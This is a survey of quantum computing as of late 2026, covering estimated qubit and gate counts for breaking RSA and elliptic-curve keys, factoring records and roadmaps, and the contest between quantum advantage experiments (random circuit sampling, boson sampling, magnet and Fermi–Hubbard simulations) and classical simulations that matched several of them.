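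Sharma and Lau (2026), in *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, instead improved the circuit and kept Gidney's hardware. The circuit looks up different values for different remainders but uses the same address, so one lookup can serve several remainders. Sharma and Lau, who used AI agents, also recalculated running times for some of the other designs. The table includes their figures for Pinnacle and the two smallest neutral-atom machines.

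| Estimate | Hardware | Physical qubits | Time to factor a 2,048-bit number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | Superconducting | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | Superconducting | under 1 million | under a week |
| Webster and colleagues, February 2026 | LDPC codes | about 110,000 | 15 days |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | Neutral atoms | about 102,000 | 97 days |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | Neutral atoms | 11,000 to 14,000 | 25 to 110 years |
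| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | Cat qubits | 22,593 | 3.1 days |
| Sharma and Lau, November 2026 | Superconducting | 997,192 | 2.7 days |

The smallest qubit estimates depend on the most demanding assumptions. Pappalardo and colleagues' design needs qubits that go about 100 years without a bit flip, far longer than anyone has measured. If bit flips occurred about once an hour, the machine would need about 45,000 qubits. Splitting the work among several machines also brings back the latency problem. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (Xue and Covey, 2026) found that with six connected modules, faster measurements eventually stop helping much because the modules must wait for each other.

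### Elliptic-curve keys

Bitcoin and many other systems use elliptic-curve keys, which need only 256 bits to give similar protection against ordinary computers. Because these keys are shorter, a quantum computer needs a shorter calculation to break them. Babbush and colleagues estimated in 2026 that a superconducting machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of the previous estimate, could break such a key in minutes. The calculation needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. To avoid helping attackers, the team withheld the circuits and published a cryptographic proof that they exist.

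Others have since reported smaller circuits. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) cites designs with 25 to 28 million Toffoli gates and 1,380 to 2,022 logical qubits.

The type of hardware affects how quickly an attacker could break a key, and therefore what they could steal. An attacker whose machine takes minutes might forge a Bitcoin payment before the network records the real one, which takes about ten minutes on average. Cain and colleagues' neutral-atom design with about 26,000 qubits would take around 10 days, so an attacker using it could steal only coins whose public keys had been visible for at least that long.

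### Existing machines and factoring records

In June 2026, *Quantum Horizon* (2026) put the largest machines at about 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits and the largest demonstrations at tens to roughly a hundred logical qubits. The physical qubit count is about a twentieth of the smallest practical RSA estimate and a thousandth of Gidney's. The gap in reliability is wider. At the error rate that Lavasani and colleagues measured for logical gates, an error would occur about once every 14,000 gates. Even the smaller elliptic-curve circuits need tens of millions of Toffoli gates, which are harder to perform than the gates in that test.

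Factoring records are much less impressive. In 2001 researchers at IBM and Stanford used seven qubits to factor 15, an unusually easy case. When powers of 2 are divided by 15, the remainders cycle through 1, 2, 4 and 8, so multiplying by 2 only rotates the four bits. For 21 the remainders are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 11, and the computer has to do actual arithmetic. In a 2025 blog post, *Why haven't quantum computers factored 21 yet?*, Craig Gidney estimated that factoring 21 takes over 100 times as many two-qubit gates as factoring 15, and he did not count any experiment so far as a genuine success.

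Published claims of factoring larger numbers often involve circuits that researchers simplified using factors they already knew. In 2013, John Smolin, Graeme Smith and Alexander Vargo showed how little such claims can mean by using the known factors of a 20,000-bit number to reduce "factoring" it to the equivalent of tossing a coin.

The record for quantum computers is a poor guide to how soon they could factor large numbers, although doubters can fairly point out that ordinary computers had factored the 896-bit challenge number RSA-896 by September 2026, as Ivezic reported. Without error correction, a quantum computer can run only a few thousand gates, too few to factor even small numbers. Once error correction works well, the resources needed grow only polynomially with the number of digits, and the record could rise very quickly. Pappalardo and colleagues therefore propose an intermediate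 test, a 512-bit problem that is related to factoring and uses all the same components. They estimate that solving it would take 21 minutes on 6,656 cat qubits.

### Roadmaps

Developers have met some of their targets for the number of qubits. In 2020 IBM announced plans to build chips with 127, 433 and 1,121 qubits over the following three years, and it built all three. None ran large error-corrected calculations, and IBM then moved to smaller chips with lower error rates. Rigetti, another maker of superconducting machines, said in 2018 it would build a 128-qubit system within a year, but its largest chip in 2023 had 84 qubits.

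Google said in 2021 that it aimed to build a useful error-corrected computer with a million physical qubits by 2029. Reaching that number from the 105 qubits on its Willow chip at the end of 2024 would require more than sixfold growth every year. A machine that large may be unnecessary for at least some problems, because estimates of the number of qubits they require are falling.

IBM's June 2025 roadmap sets targets for logical qubits and gates instead. IBM plans to build Starling, with 200 logical qubits and 100 million gates, in 2029, and Blue Jay, with 2,000 logical qubits and a billion gates, in 2033. Starling would have too few logical qubits to break either kind of key, but Blue Jay would be roughly large enough to break both, since one run of Gidney's factoring method needs about 1,400 logical qubits and 700 million Toffoli gates.

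## Quantum sampling experiments and their classical challengers

Quantum computers large enough to break encryption do not exist yet. To find out whether current ones can beat classical computers at anything, researchers give them a task that suits a noisy quantum machine and is as hard as possible for a classical one. Usually the task is to draw random samples from the output of a quantum circuit. Google first claimed quantum advantage this way in 2019. Many similar claims have followed, and programmers have since matched several of the results on classical computers, including the first.

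### Random circuit sampling and its score

In random circuit sampling, the computer starts with every qubit at 0 and runs a series of cycles. Each cycle applies a random gate to every qubit, then two-qubit gates to pairs of qubits. Measuring all n qubits at the end gives one string of n bits, and the computer repeats the circuit to collect thousands or millions of strings. Interference makes some strings more likely than others, and the task is to produce strings with the probabilities set by the circuit.

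To score the samples, researchers calculate the probability p that a perfect machine would have given each one. The cross-entropy score is

score = 2ⁿ × (mean of p over the samples) − 1

Suppose a two-qubit circuit should give 00 half the time, 01 30% of the time, 10 20% of the time and 11 never. A machine that returns random strings gets a mean p of 0.25 and a score of 4 × 0.25 − 1 = 0. A perfect machine gets a mean of 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38 and a score of 0.52. For large random circuits the perfect score is 1, because a perfect machine's samples are on average twice as probable as random strings. On such a circuit, a machine that returned a correct sample 0.2% of the time and a random string otherwise would score 0.002. If the noise is weak enough, the score therefore approximates the fidelity, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely the machine's quantum state matches the ideal one.

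The score requires the ideal probabilities, which are hard to calculate on ordinary computers and which nobody can calculate for the largest circuits. Hangleiter (2026), in *Has quantum advantage been achieved?*, points out that low-fidelity samples can even be easier to imitate than to check, because a program can take shortcuts to imitate them but needs accurate probabilities to score them.

Researchers therefore estimate the score from easier circuits. They may run smaller circuits and extrapolate, or remove the gates that connect different parts of the chip so that a classical computer can simulate each part separately. They may also run a circuit forwards and then backwards and count how often the qubits return to their starting values.

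### How classical computers overtook Sycamore

In October 2019, Google reported that its Sycamore chip had run 20 cycles on 53 qubits and produced a million samples in 200 seconds, with an estimated fidelity of 0.2%. Google calculated that Summit, then the fastest supercomputer, would need 10,000 years for the same task. *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (LaRose, 2024) recounts that the first challenge, from IBM, appeared two days before Google's paper because a draft had leaked. IBM argued that Summit could finish in days if it stored all 2⁵³ amplitudes in its memory and on its hard disks, though nobody has tried this.

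Google's 10,000-year estimate was for one classical method. The faster methods that followed use tensor networks. A tensor network represents each gate as a small array of numbers, linked to the arrays of the gates before and after it. To find the amplitude of one output string, a program multiplies linked arrays two at a time until a single number remains.

The order greatly affects the amount of computation. Multiplying a row of 1,000 numbers by one 1,000 × 1,000 matrix and then by another takes 2 million multiplications, but multiplying the two matrices first takes more than a billion. In a circuit with hundreds of gates, a bad order produces intermediate arrays that no computer could store. Even the best order produces large arrays if the circuit creates a lot of entanglement. In February 2020, a better search for good orders cut the estimate for Summit to 195 days.

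In March 2021, *Simulating the Sycamore quantum supremacy circuits* reported a million strings with a score of 0.739, far above Sycamore's 0.002. The calculation took about five days on 60 GPUs. But the strings all had the same values for 32 of their 53 bits, so they were not independent samples like Sycamore's.

In *Solving the Sampling Problem of the Sycamore Quantum Circuits*, Pan, Chen and Zhang (2021) produced the first million independent samples, using 512 GPUs for 15 hours. They cut eight links in the network by fixing each to one of its two possible values. Each cut halves the fidelity because it discards half of the contributions to the final state. Eight cuts leave a fidelity of 1/256, or about 0.4%, which was still higher than Sycamore's. They also arranged the calculation so that all million samples needed only one pass through the network.

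In *Leapfrogging Sycamore* (2024), Zhao, Zhong and colleagues finally beat Sycamore's speed. Their program estimated probabilities for 1,024 times as many strings as it needed and kept the most likely ones. This multiplies the score by the natural logarithm of 1,024, or about 6.9, so the program could reach a score of 0.002 with 0.03% of the full calculation. On 1,432 GPUs, it produced 3 million samples in 86 seconds, while Sycamore took 600. It used 13.7 kilowatt-hours of electricity, compared with 4.3 to cool Sycamore for the same task.

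Keeping the most likely strings raises the score but not the fidelity, which was about 0.02%, a tenth of Sycamore's. The program therefore beat Sycamore on the measure Google had chosen but reproduced the quantum state less accurately. The 10,000-year estimate was for Summit, which had 27,648 GPUs, though older ones, so nearly all of the improvement since then came from better methods.

### Boson sampling

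Boson sampling is a similar test that uses light. Identical photons enter a network of beam splitters, which are partly reflecting mirrors, and detectors record where they come out. The probability of each pattern depends on the permanent of a table of complex numbers. The permanent has the same n! terms as the determinant used in the matching algorithms described earlier, but adds them without minus signs. The shortcuts for calculating determinants don't work without those signs, and nobody knows a fast way to calculate permanents in general. Most large experiments use a variant called Gaussian boson sampling, which starts with squeezed light, whose photons are created in pairs.

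The main weakness of these experiments is photon loss, which reduces the quantum correlations in the output and makes it easier to simulate. According to Hangleiter, classical programs have now simulated every boson sampling experiment except Jiuzhang 4.0, built at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC). *Robust quantum computational advantage with programmable 3050-photon Gaussian boson sampling* (Pan, 2025) reports that Jiuzhang 4.0 detected up to 3,050 photons at once, compared with 255 in the largest earlier experiment.

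*Квантовый компьютер за 25 микросекунд решил задачу*, an October 2026 article in the Russian newspaper Российская газета, reported that a Chinese quantum computer had taken 25 microseconds to solve a problem that would take the supercomputer El Capitan 10⁴² years. The article does not name the machine, but the figures match those for Jiuzhang 4.0, which needs about 25 microseconds per sample. Like Google's 10,000-year figure, the 10⁴² years is an estimate for one classical method.

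### Later claims and where they stand

The table lists the main claims between Sycamore and the IBM experiments of 2026. "Simulated" means someone has reproduced the samples on ordinary computers. LaRose was more cautious in 2024, saying only that a powerful enough classical computer could probably simulate the photonic experiments before Jiuzhang 4.0.

| Date | Machine | Size | Status in late 2026 |
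|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Jiuzhang (USTC) | 76 photons | Simulated |
| June 2021 | Zuchongzhi (USTC) | 56 qubits, 20 cycles | Within reach of simulation |
| June 2021 | Jiuzhang 2.0 (USTC) | 113 photons | Simulated |
| September 2021 | Zuchongzhi (USTC) | 60 qubits, 24 cycles | Challenged, not simulated |
| June 2022 | Borealis (Xanadu) | 219 photons | Simulated |
| April 2023 | Sycamore (Google) | 67 qubits, 32 cycles; 70 qubits, 24 cycles | Not simulated |
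| April 2023 | Jiuzhang 3.0 (USTC) | 255 photons | Simulated |
| June 2024 | H2 (Quantinuum) | 56 qubits, 20 cycles | Not simulated |
| December 2024 | Willow (Google) | 105-qubit chip, 40 cycles | No known simulation |
| December 2024 | Zuchongzhi 3.0 (USTC) | 83 qubits, 32 cycles | Not simulated |
| August 2025 | Jiuzhang 4.0 (USTC) | 3,050 photons | Not simulated |
| November 2025 | Helios (Quantinuum) | 98 qubits, 26 cycles | Not simulated |

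Google claimed that its Willow chip took under five minutes to do a computation that would take a leading supercomputer 10²⁵ years. Larger circuits have remained too hard to simulate because the best known classical methods save work only in proportion to the fidelity. Aiming for a fidelity of 0.1% cuts the work by a factor of 1,000, but in a deep enough circuit, adding ten qubits increases it by about the same factor.

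### IBM's Nighthawk r2

In September 2026, researchers from the company BlueQubit reported a run on Nighthawk r2, a 120-qubit IBM chip that customers can use over the internet. *IBM's Quantum Computer Completes in 19 Seconds What Could Take a Supercomputer* (Starr, 2026) gives the original figures: the chip used 61 qubits to produce a million samples in 19 seconds, and the team estimated that the supercomputer Frontier would need about 110 years to do the same.

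The team has since run a larger circuit, with 78 qubits and 40 cycles. The 1 December version of *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers* (Sedrakyan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a million samples in 22 seconds. The team estimates that Frontier would need 2.7 million years with tensor networks. It would need only 1,200 years if it could store every amplitude, but at 8 bytes each, the 2⁷⁸ amplitudes would fill about 2.4 trillion terabytes.

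The estimated fidelity is only 0.018%. It comes from running circuits forwards and backwards and from splitting the chip into three or four parts, and these methods agreed at every depth from 20 to 40 cycles. The samples could not confirm the estimate, even if all the ideal probabilities were known. With a million samples, random variation in the score is about 0.001, more than five times the expected score of 0.00018. Collecting 30 million samples would take only 11 minutes and would reduce the variation to about the size of the expected score, but the ideal probabilities would still be infeasible to calculate. Sedrakyan and colleagues acknowledge that a classical program could match the score alone with far less computation than it would need to match the fidelity.

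### Encoded circuits that researchers can check

IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago announced an experiment in July 2026 that was meant to be both hard to simulate and possible to check. Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, start with a circuit that is easy to check and then make it harder to simulate:

1. They build a random circuit from Clifford gates only. An ordinary computer can simulate it, so they know which combinations of measurements should always give the same result. Testing a random selection of these combinations gives the fidelity directly.
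2. They add check qubits that detect errors during the run, and keep only the runs in which no check finds one, about 1 in 2,600. This makes the fidelity 131 times higher, at 0.38.
3. They insert T gates, which are not Clifford gates and usually make a circuit much harder to simulate. They put them only where the checks do not react to them, so the checks still catch the same errors. On IBM's hardware, T gates add no noise because the control software implements them by adjusting later pulses.
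4. The T gates can still turn some harmless errors into harmful ones. Simulations put the resulting loss of fidelity at no more than about 0.01. After allowing for statistical error, the fidelity is at least 0.349 with 95% confidence.

These numbers are for a revised circuit with 64 data qubits, 12 check qubits and 314 T gates, which produced 1,389 samples in 14.5 minutes. The lower bound still depends on assumptions about the device, including that the T gates are noiseless. But obtaining it doesn't require simulating the hard circuit, and unlike the cross-entropy method, it allows errors to vary between qubits and to be correlated.

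The team revised the circuit because Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026), in *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, had simulated the first version. Its 70 qubits formed a line, so a tensor-network program could work along the line from end to end instead of following the circuit through time. The largest array had 2³⁵ entries, where 35 is half the number of layers, and the number of T gates did not affect its size. On 256 GPUs, the program calculated the exact probabilities of all 2,051 published samples in 37 minutes. This undermined the claim that the circuit was beyond the reach of classical computers, but it supported the fidelity estimate, since a variant of the cross-entropy score came to 0.35, consistent with the run's lower bound of 0.284.

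The revised circuit joined the ends of the line to form a ring. In November 2026, Qiu, Qing and colleagues reproduced that task too, in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*. Eight GPUs produced 1,389 samples with a fidelity of at least 0.908 in 864 seconds, compared with 870 for the quantum computer.

The checking method had made the circuit easier to simulate. The checks react to T gates in most early positions, so the experimenters had to put 278 of the 314 T gates in the last ten of the 73 layers. A late T gate can influence few other qubits before the measurement and adds little to the computation needed for a classical simulation. Within a week, the experimenters posted a new circuit with 35 T gates in its first half. Qiu and colleagues' methods cannot simulate it, but it uses only 7 checks and has a guaranteed fidelity of only 0.162. Qiu and colleagues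 stress that this does not prove a general trade-off, and that a better design might combine many early T gates with high fidelity.

### Complement sampling

*Quantum Computers Just Passed a Test That Classical Computers Fundamentally Can't* (Starr, 2026) describes how Quantinuum tested its H2 machine on a game with a proven classical limit. A referee secretly divides all strings of n bits into two equal groups, A and B. The player receives a random string from A and must return one from B. A classical player can only guess among the other strings. The guess is right 67% of the time with four strings and 53% of the time with 16, and the chance approaches 50% as n grows.

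The quantum player receives a superposition of all the strings in A. It can turn this into a superposition of all the strings in B with one reflection about the average, the operation used in Grover's algorithm. With four strings, the two in A start with amplitude 0.71 and the two in B with 0, so reflecting them about the average of 0.35 swaps the two values. A perfect machine therefore always wins. H2 beat the classical limit in every experiment, using up to 55 qubits.

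The result is easy to check, and the limit relies on no unproven assumption. But the quantum player receives a quantum state that contains information about the whole group, while the classical player receives a single string. The game shows that quantum inputs can be more useful than classical samples, which is different from solving the same problem faster.

### Has quantum advantage been achieved?

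Hangleiter argues that quantum advantage has been achieved, although fewer than half of the researchers he informally polled agreed. He thinks many dismissed the idea when classical computers caught up with Sycamore and had not followed the larger experiments since. He compares the situation to the Bell tests of the 1980s, which convinced most physicists that entanglement is real before later experiments closed the remaining loopholes.

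One objection is that the fidelity of the hardest circuits is extrapolated. Hangleiter replies that several independent methods give the same answer, and that it would be a strange coincidence if they all failed just where the circuits become too hard to simulate. Later calculations support him. When classical methods became good enough to compute Sycamore's score, it agreed with Google's estimate, and Manabe and colleagues' result was consistent with IBM's. Estimates of how long a classical computer would need have been much less reliable.

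Another objection is that a program can cheat on the score. LaRose describes one that simulated the two halves of Sycamore's circuit separately and reached 12% of Sycamore's score in about a second on one GPU. Such programs do worse as circuits get deeper. Hangleiter estimates that on circuits like Google's and USTC's, they lose 33% to 39% of their score with each extra cycle, while the quantum machines lose 18% to 33%. The quantum machines are ahead, but the margin is small enough that a better cheating program could close it.

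Hangleiter says the strongest objection is that the theoretical evidence for hardness applies to nearly perfect samples, while the superconducting machines have fidelities of around 0.1% and Quantinuum's around 10%. If the error rate per gate stays fixed as circuits grow, a classical algorithm can sample from them in polynomial time. Hangleiter answers that error rates have fallen as machines have grown, and that error correction should continue this trend. For the circuits run so far, the evidence of hardness is that nobody has simulated the larger ones despite years of effort. That supports an advantage over today's classical methods, but a better method could still remove it, as happened twice within four months with IBM's circuits.

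The samples are still not useful. Hangleiter himself calls random circuit sampling nearly useless, and Alexey Fedorov, head of the Russian Quantum Center, told Rossiyskaya Gazeta that the next step is to show an advantage on practical problems. Simulations of magnets, materials and molecules are closer to that goal.

The most direct use of sampling would be certified randomness, random numbers that a user can trust without trusting the machine that produced them. The user sends a new random circuit and demands samples within seconds, too quickly for a classical computer to simulate it, then calculates the score on a supercomputer. A high score is evidence that the samples came from quantum measurements, whose results nobody could have known in advance. Qiu and colleagues cite an experiment that used supercomputers to check samples this way. The circuits must be too hard to simulate in seconds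 but easy enough to check afterwards, so this method cannot use the largest ones. Cryptographic tests avoid this heavy computation, but according to Hangleiter they require a quantum computer about as large as factoring does.

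## Quantum simulations of physical systems and their classical challengers

Richard Feynman proposed in 1982 that the natural use for a quantum computer is to simulate other quantum systems, such as magnets, molecules and the electrons in metals. These simulations don't need a large dataset and, unlike random circuit sampling, they can answer questions that physicists ask.

The result of a quantum simulation is usually an average. To find out how magnetised a material becomes, for example, researchers run the same circuit thousands of times and average the measurements. Another quantum computer repeating the experiment should get the same average, whereas random samples would differ.

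But averages can also be much easier for classical computers. Kshetrimayum, Jahromi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum Advantage*, explain that a program needs only the gates that can influence the qubits being measured. Suppose 127 qubits form a row, and each qubit can affect only its immediate neighbours in each step. After five steps, the state of one qubit depends on at most five qubits on each side. A program can calculate that qubit's average from 2¹¹, or 2,048, amplitudes instead of 2¹²⁷. To draw samples of all 127 qubits, it would have to account for the whole circuit.

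### IBM's 127-qubit experiment

In 2023 IBM simulated a magnet on its 127-qubit Eagle chip. Each qubit represented a spin, a tiny magnet that can point up or down. In every step, neighbouring spins interacted and then all the spins turned by a chosen angle. The team ran up to 20 steps and measured the average magnetisation and more complicated averages that combined 10 or 17 spins.

IBM had no error correction, so it used zero-noise extrapolation. The team deliberately increased the noise, measured how the average changed and extrapolated back to estimate its value without noise. For example, if an average is 0.6 at the normal noise level and 0.36 at twice that level, each unit of noise multiplies it by 0.6, so the noiseless value should be 1.

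Exact calculations confirmed some of the five-step results. For harder cases, IBM compared the chip with tensor networks that store a quantum state as one array of numbers per qubit. The size of the links between the arrays, called the bond dimension, limits how much entanglement the network can represent. IBM's networks became inaccurate when the spins were strongly entangled, and the team concluded that the chip had outperformed the leading classical methods.

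Other groups soon improved on it. Joseph Tindall of the Flatiron Institute and colleagues calculated the five-step magnetisation in less than 10 seconds on a laptop, and another group needed about 2 seconds per data point. Both groups also calculated the 17-spin average more accurately than the chip had measured it. Kshetrimayum and colleagues, some of whom were in the second group, work at Multiverse Computing, which develops tensor-network software.

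IBM had used networks of the wrong shape. One arranged the qubits in a line that snaked across the chip, which put many neighbouring qubits far apart in the network. Another fitted the 127 qubits into a square grid with 195 sites. The successful simulations used networks that copied the chip's layout, a pattern of hexagons in which each qubit has only about 2.5 neighbours on average. They used belief propagation or a close relative, which estimates the influence of the rest of the network on each array through one link at a time, as if the links led to separate parts of the network. The estimate is exact if the network has no loops, and IBM's chip has only large loops.

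For 20 steps, the classical methods disagree with each other at some angles, and no exact answer is available to show which is right.

### D-Wave's spin glasses

D-Wave's machines are quantum annealers, which gradually change the interactions among thousands of qubits during a run instead of running circuits of gates. In *Science* in 2025, D-Wave reported simulations of spin glasses, magnets in which random couplings push some pairs of spins to align and others to point in opposite directions. The machine started each run with a strong field that dominated the couplings, then reduced the field within nanoseconds. From many samples of the final state, the team calculated how strongly each pair of spins was correlated.

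The annealer's error stayed roughly constant as the square, cubic and diamond lattices grew. A one-dimensional tensor network needed an exponentially growing bond dimension to match it. D-Wave estimated that matching the largest simulations would take the Frontier supercomputer millions of years, 700 petabytes of storage and about as much electricity as the world uses in a year.

Two groups answered with methods better suited to these lattices. Linda Mauron and Giuseppe Carleo of EPFL in Switzerland simulated diamond lattices by adjusting a compact formula for the quantum state as time advanced. The Flatiron team again used belief propagation, on two- and three-dimensional networks. The method's errors were smaller than the annealer's on an 8 × 8 square lattice and on diamond lattices, and similar on cubic ones. Simulating a 50-qubit diamond lattice took about an hour, compared with several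 days for a line-shaped network on the same hardware. For a fixed annealing time, the amount of computation grew only in proportion to the number of qubits, and the team simulated more than 300 qubits.

D-Wave replied that these simulations did not cover every size and quantity in its experiment. Kshetrimayum and colleagues agree that the Flatiron work left out the most complex lattices, the largest three-dimensional systems and the longest annealing times. It also did not reconstruct the full quantum state or calculate averages involving four spins at once. They consider it unsettled whether the experiment showed quantum advantage. The estimate of millions of years, however, applies to a method that nobody would now choose for most of these lattices.

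### Google's Quantum Echoes

In October 2025 Google announced an experiment on its Willow chip called Quantum Echoes. It measures how a small disturbance spreads:

1. The chip runs a random circuit forwards.
2. It applies a gate to one qubit, the disturbance.
3. It runs the circuit backwards.
4. It measures a different qubit, some distance away.

The disturbance makes the result depend on the details of the circuit, because without it the backward run would exactly undo the forward run and return the measured qubit to its starting value. The hardest version runs the first three steps twice, with a gate applied to the measured qubit between the two rounds.

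One 65-qubit circuit took 2.1 hours on the chip. Google estimated that the Frontier supercomputer would take 3.2 years, about 13,000 times as long.

The average result over many random circuits is easy to calculate classically, so Google tested how well each method predicted the differences between circuits. It scored each method by dividing the typical variation between circuits by the typical error. A method whose results are unrelated to the right answers scores about 0.7. On 40-qubit circuits, Google's chip scored 5.4. The best classical method scored 5.3 for one component of the signal but only 1.1 for another.

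Google did not originally try belief propagation, the method that had overtaken IBM's experiment and challenged D-Wave's. *Tensor Networks with Belief Propagation Cannot Feasibly Simulate Google's Quantum Echoes Experiment* (Bermejo, Villalong and colleagues, 2026) tested it on the simpler version with one echo and found that it failed with as few as 23 qubits. The circuits create so much entanglement that the network can hardly compress the state, so an exact calculation would take less computation. The method worked when the team replaced the gates with ones that create little entanglement.

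This is good evidence against one method, but the team works at Google, which also made the classical attempts that Kshetrimayum and colleagues describe. The advantage applies only to the version with two echoes. Bermejo and colleagues expect that a different classical method could reproduce the simpler version with up to 95 qubits, given substantial but realistic resources.

Google also suggests that the echoes could help chemists work out a molecule's shape from nuclear magnetic resonance measurements, but it has so far demonstrated this only on small systems.

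### IBM's 2026 simulations

In July 2026, IBM announced three demonstrations of quantum advantage in *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation*. One was the encoded-circuit sampling experiment described earlier. The other two used IBM's Heron chips to simulate magnets.

In the first, the company Qedma and its partners studied a magnet driven by repeated pulses. Such a system normally heats up until its magnetisation disappears. Exact simulations of up to 35 spins showed a magnetisation that instead kept oscillating, about once every four pulses, but the oscillation was weaker in larger systems. The question was whether it would vanish in a very large one. Leviatan, Watad and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving Structure in Prethermal Floquet Dynamics with Precision Quantum Computation*, fitted the strength of the oscillation with N spins to the formula

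A(N) = a × e^(−√N/ξ) + c

where a and ξ describe how it weakens and c is the strength that remains in a very large system. The small systems alone gave a 68% range for c of −0.004 to 0.012, which includes zero. Adding quantum results for 51 and 74 spins narrowed the range to 0.008 to 0.011. The oscillation therefore probably survives, at least on the narrow ladder-shaped lattices in the experiment and if the formula is right.

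Up to the 16th pulse, the team could run many altered versions of the circuit and combine the results so that the errors cancel on average, provided its model of the noise is accurate. This method needs too many runs for longer circuits, so the results up to the 30th pulse rely on zero-noise extrapolation. The two methods agreed where both were available, and Quantinuum machines gave matching results at selected points.

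Belief propagation was reliable only up to about the 12th pulse. Another method works backwards from the measurement and tracks how it depends on combinations of qubits. Two versions of this calculation disagreed after about seven pulses, even with about a trillion combinations on 12,888 nodes of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Leviatan and colleagues estimate that a reliable answer would need around 10³⁰ combinations. They accept that a better classical method may still reproduce their results.

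The second experiment, by IBM and Algorithmiq, used 56 qubits to measure an echo similar to Google's. Barron, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Estimation in the Absence of Classical Verification*, corrected for noise by first running the circuit without a disturbance, which should give an echo of exactly 1. If that run gives 0.2 and a run with a disturbance gives 0.14, the corrected result is 0.14/0.2, or 0.7. The correction assumes that noise weakens both signals by the same factor.

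To test the assumption, Barron and colleagues repeated the experiment with five different noise settings across two chips. The uncorrected signals varied by a factor of two, but the corrected ones agreed to within 0.03, although they could still share the same error. One leading classical method agreed with the quantum results at one end of the range of circuits, and another agreed at the opposite end. In the middle, both methods disagreed with the quantum results and with each other. Barron and colleagues conclude only that the quantum result is the most credible of those they compared.

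IBM (2026) nevertheless called the experiment a demonstration of quantum advantage, noting that no classical method had given reliable results for the whole range in eight months of open challenge. PostQuantum's *IBM Declares a “Quantum Advantage Era.” The Three Papers Make Different Claims* (2026) objects that the announcement treats different levels of evidence as equal.

### An exchange on the advantage tracker

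IBM, Algorithmiq, BlueQubit and the Flatiron Institute helped launch a public website for such contests in November 2025. IBM's *Quantum Advantage Tracker* reports 30 submissions and describes in detail one exchange about peaked circuits, which look random but produce one particular bit string unusually often. The designer knows the string in advance, so anyone's answer is easy to check.

In October 2025 BlueQubit used a Quantinuum machine to find the string in about two hours, a task it estimated would take its classical method 3.2 million years. In November an IBM chip began to outperform BlueQubit's classical methods on its own version of the problem, but within days a classical method from IBM researchers beat both. In December better calibration let the chip solve larger circuits, with 5,000 two-qubit gates, in under 12 minutes, compared with an estimated time of almost four months for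 classical methods. By February 2026, new classical methods solved BlueQubit's problems in anywhere from a few seconds to an hour, faster than either quantum machine.

The estimate of 3.2 million years stood for about four months. Submitting a claim to the tracker is therefore a useful test, but if the claim survives there for a few months, that is only moderate evidence that the problem is hard. According to PostQuantum, the tracker still listed IBM's three July experiments as candidates.

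### The 3,000-fold speedup for the Fermi–Hubbard model

The Fermi–Hubbard model describes electrons that hop between neighbouring sites and interact when two share a site. Many physicists think its two-dimensional version contains the main ingredients of high-temperature superconductivity. The one-dimensional version is much easier to simulate with tensor networks, because the network can be a line.

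In May 2026 the company Q-CTRL reported that an IBM chip had simulated the one-dimensional Fermi-Hubbard model about 3,000 times as fast as a classical computer. In *Fast, accurate, high-resolution simulation of large-scale Fermi-Hubbard models*, Hartnett, Najafi and colleagues (2026) used 120 qubits to represent 60 sites and followed the electrons through 30 time steps. The chip's runs took 2 minutes and 46 seconds in total, while the widely used program ITensor took more than 160 hours on 32 virtual processor cores. The two sets of results agreed to within about 1% for most of the simulated time but then diverged, and Hartnett and colleagues could not tell which was right.

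In June, Rausch, Singh and colleagues at Multiverse settled the question in *Pushing the Classical Frontier of 1D Fermi–Hubbard Quench Dynamics* (2026). They ran the calculation on GPUs and used an additional symmetry of the model to derive many of the numbers in the network from others. This let them raise the bond dimension from 4,096 to about 62,000.

| Calculation | Time | Time relative to the quantum chip |
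|---|---|---|
| IBM chip, 120 qubits | 2 min 46 s | 1 |
| ITensor on 32 virtual cores | over 160 h | over 3,000 |
| TeNPy, another public program, on the same cores | about 23 h | about 500 |
| Rausch and colleagues, one GPU, similar precision to ITensor | 1 h 40 min | about 36 |
| Rausch and colleagues, one GPU, accurate to the end | 4 h 6 min | about 89 |

Rausch and colleagues say their work cuts the advantage to 36-fold, a figure that Hartnett and colleagues now also give. But the run behind that figure becomes inaccurate towards the end, as ITensor's did. A run that stays accurate throughout takes 89 times as long as the quantum chip. The new calculation also confirmed that the chip's results were right in the disputed period, and continued past the time the chip had reached.

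The quantum chip was therefore accurate and faster than the best classical calculation so far. But its running time of 2 minutes and 46 seconds excludes preparing the circuits and processing the results. The classical calculation needed only one GPU, so the quantum computer is not necessarily cheaper, even though it ran for less time.

### What keeps a system hard for classical methods

These contests show that adding qubits or time steps is not enough to make an experiment too hard to simulate classically. Kshetrimayum and colleagues identify several features that are more likely to do so. One is a layout with many short loops and many neighbours per site, which makes belief propagation unreliable. Most qubits in Willow's square grid have four neighbours, which partly explains why Google's experiment has been harder to simulate than IBM's 2023 experiment.

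Frustration is another such feature. If three spins form a triangle and each should point opposite to the other two, at least one pair can't. On a lattice of triangles, these conflicts link distant parts of the system. Systems close to a quantum phase transition, where the material changes from one kind of order to another, are also hard to simulate classically because correlations extend over long distances. The entanglement must also grow quickly, since otherwise a network with a moderate bond dimension can still represent the state.

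The same features can make an experiment harder for quantum computers. More complicated interactions may need more gates or better control, which increases the effect of noise. Kshetrimayum and colleagues, whose company has challenged several quantum claims, still expect that modest increases in size or connectivity could shift the balance decisively towards quantum hardware, because tensor networks are near their practical limits for highly entangled circuits with 100 to 200 qubits.

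### Usefulness so far

None of these experiments has saved time or money on a problem that someone needed solved. The Qedma result comes closest to a scientific discovery, but it concerns a model the team chose partly because it is hard to simulate classically. IBM (2026) suggests that such work could lead to better optoelectronics and light-induced superconductors, but this would require much more research.

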